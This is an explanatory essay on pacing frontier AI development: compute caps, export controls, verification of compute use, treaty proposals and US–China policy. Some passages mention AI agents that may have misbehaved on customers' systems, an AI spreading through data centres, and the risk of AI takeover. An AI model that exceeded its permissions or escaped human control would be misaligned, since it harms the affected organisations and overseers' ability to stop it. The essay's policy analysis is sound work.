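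In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would first give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they could check both its finished models and how it trains them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step straight away, but said parts of the second would need government help because they are legally difficult. Competition law, for instance, generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

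In November Amodei outlined a law to make some of this compulsory. It would require companies to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still regards a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow American companies while keeping the controls on China. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the Chip Security Act and two other bills to tighten those controls.

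Embedded evaluators may be a weak check on AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government makes them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them did, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were supposed to check. Amodei's proposed law would address the first objection, but without it, a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

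Parrack's case for pacing is about national security. He argues that America's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. By his estimate, a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, so it could match that lab's research spending with 29% of its own budget. If it spent twice as much as the Chinese lab, it would use 57% and its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast. Its lead would keep growing, and it could use the other 43% for safety, security or customers.

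He also suggests that pacing might not slow a company down, because rushing causes setbacks. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. A steadier company might have avoided some of this. Pacing probably still slows a company, though by less than it seems. If one company loses three months in a year to setbacks from rushing and another loses six by working at half speed, the slower company is still behind.

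### Would the lead survive?

Parrack considers three ways the plan could fail. China might pool its compute when American companies can't, the export controls might stop working, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of compute that each company uses for research into new capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while 51% goes to serving customers, 11% to screening for misuse, and 11% to other research, such as safety work. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

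Under the square-root rule, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would slow an American lab to about 48% of its previous speed. If the lab starts nine months ahead and its Chinese rival doesn't slow down, how quickly the rival catches up depends on how much compute China gathers into its leading project.

| Compute of China's leading project | American speed compared with China's, before the cap | After the cap | Time until a nine-month lead is gone |
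|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.9 times | 0.9 times | 8 years |
| Doubled by pooling | 1.3 times | 0.6 times | 2 years |
| Raised to equal the American lab's | Equal | 0.5 times | 17 months |

Even in the last case, the lead lasts about five months longer than the year Larsen and Dean hope to gain. If China pooled nothing, the United States would lose only about one month of its lead during that year. Pooling is therefore a good reason not to pace alone for several years, but a weak reason not to do so for one year. These figures rely heavily on Parrack's estimate of research speed, which implies a larger gap than actually exists.

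They also assume that China would lose nothing when American research slowed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate abilities that Chinese labs develop themselves from those they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and using American models in their own work. If half of China's speed came from American progress and rose and fell with it, the lead in the last row would last almost three years instead of 17 months. Nobody knows the real share. tilmanr and Schaeffer focus mostly on distillation, which plausibly contributes a lot and may be easier to stop than the others.

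A failure of export controls would reduce America's lead more than pacing would. Pacing leaves the United States with just as many chips, and under Larsen and Dean's plan more of them would run AI for customers, which could include defenders. If China could buy chips freely, America would lose its advantage in research speed and most of its advantage in the number of AI copies it could run. Parrack's argument therefore depends on the controls holding.

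The United States could lose its lead by misjudging it. Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models range from three months to a year, so a government that waited for clear evidence of a tie might find that it was already behind. It could instead decide in advance to return to full speed once the best estimate of the lead fell to, say, five months. Because pacing leaves the chips in place, companies could move them back to research quickly.

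Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company. The company would stop research into new capabilities, move its staff to safety and product work, and resume the research if others didn't follow. But he warns that companies aren't used to making such decisions on ambiguous evidence. Returning to full speed might also be politically easier than slowing down again, so a false alarm could end the policy.

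Zuckerberg's view that even a month's delay could endanger the American lead makes most sense if the lead is about two months, as in his example. A month is half of that lead but only a ninth of a nine-month lead, and the United States would still have far more chips to run its models. A month's delay does lose more progress as AI speeds up research, because a company that works twice as fast would have done twice as much in that month. But the delay also helps the company's safety researchers more if the models would otherwise have changed twice as much.

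Mowshowitz makes the opposite criticism of Amodei. He argues that Anthropic encourages better safety practices but is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Larsen and Dean also doubt that pacing is enough. They think a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to put stronger limits in place.

### What could inspectors check?

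Stronger limits would eventually have to include China. Anthropic thinks talks on safety are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its advantage in compute, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement that slows AI development in both countries. For that to work, China has to believe that the pressure would ease if it agreed, and the United States can't offer to relax chip controls that it presents as permanent.

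Each side would also need to check what the other was doing. Inspectors could estimate the number of chips from the sales records of the few companies that make them, then compare that number with the electricity a site uses. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and cooling is included, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. If a site that declared 50,000 such chips was using 140 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to look inside.

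Neither check shows what the chips are doing. For that, Larsen and Dean propose that companies keep a database of every job they run, listing the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the purpose, the user, the model and the data. An auditor could check that the recorded hours match the total available. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month, so if its records covered only 65 million, about a tenth of its computing would be unexplained.

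A company could also keep complete records of its computing but lie about what it was for. It might label an experiment as safety research, or use customers' conversations to train its next model. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to handle such lies, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all of a company's compute, one that declared 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%. Its research would then be nearly a fifth faster than the cap allowed, which is a serious advantage but much smaller than the one it would gain by leaving the agreement.

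Larsen and Dean developed these checks for companies, and a hostile government would be harder to check. It could refuse entry to some buildings or keep smuggled chips at a secret site. Inspections would also expose each country's commercial and military secrets.

### Why a fixed cap wears out

Some proposals would limit the size of training runs directly. Plan S, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Plan S is one of the plans that Larsen and Dean suggest adopting during the year gained by pacing.

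An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed does about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second. A run of 10^24 therefore takes about 950 of these chips for a month. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding that many, but better algorithms keep reducing the number. If *g* is the yearly improvement in efficiency, the number of chips that can train an equally good model in a month after *t* years is

950 / *g*^*t*

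With a threefold improvement each year, the number falls to about 106 after two years and 4 after five. At 16-fold a year, the rate one of the earlier estimates gave for matching older models, it would fall to 4 in two years. To keep the same ability out of reach, the treaty would have to lower its limit every year until it covered machines that fit in a cupboard. CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year, counting cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

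The limit might lose its effect more slowly than this, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. If the treaty slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.5-fold a year, a secret project would still need about 125 chips after five years. Plan S would also restrict some AI research, but officials would then have to monitor what people wrote and discussed as well as activity in data centres. A limit on training would also leave the owners of existing models free to run them on as many chips as they liked.

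A compute cap therefore works best for gaining a few years. That may be enough time to improve security or learn how to control more capable systems, if governments use it for that.

### A way to cut the world's compute

In his emergency plan, Buterin accepts that any such delay would be temporary. In *d/acc: one year later*, he proposes giving the world the ability to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Each large-scale AI machine would contain a secure chip that let it keep running only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could authorise one country's data centres without authorising all the others.

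Cutting compute would slow research by less than the size of the cut. By the square-root rule, a 90% cut leaves research at about 32% of its normal speed, and a 99% cut leaves it at about 10%. Two years under a 99% cut would allow two to three months of normal progress. These numbers are very rough because the rule comes from much smaller differences in compute.

Unlike export controls, the plan gives nobody a lead. It would be more useful than a compute lead against an AI spreading through data centres, because people could switch off the machines the AI was using without having to outmatch it. But the shutdown would also stop defenders' machines and most of the AI services that hospitals and businesses had come to rely on. Because every machine needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI by refusing to sign. Chips made before the rule would lack the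 secure component, and a government planning to cheat could hoard them.

### What governments have done so far

Governments have mostly used their control over chips to preserve a lead. Their commitments to caution are voluntary or still unwritten.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with leaders of six companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The accord asks companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*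 (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but described it as only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Talks between the United States and China have made uneven progress. In September the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. About a week after the summit that produced the hotline, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), by Catherine Thorbecke, reports that when Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't explain what these were. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part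 in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

The most restrictive American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason's main objection is that the definitions are broad enough to cover existing systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Slowing down has some public support. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8%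 said too slowly.

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on overseas data centres, November 2026 | Yes, in force since 19 November | Chinese companies' access to compute |
| Chip Security Act and related bills | Only if Congress passes them | Smuggling and sales to China |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Unsafe practices at the companies that signed, but not their speed |
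| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No, a voluntary commitment | Anthropic's ability to hide problems |
| US–China incident hotline | It has no power to stop either side's research | The risk of misunderstanding after an incident |
| "Joint guardrails" from the Shenzhen talks | No published text | Unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only if it becomes law | Superintelligence and advanced AI development |

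The only measure in the table that already has legal force holds China back but does not slow American companies. Chinese officials therefore have much better evidence that the United States intends to stay ahead than that it intends to be careful.
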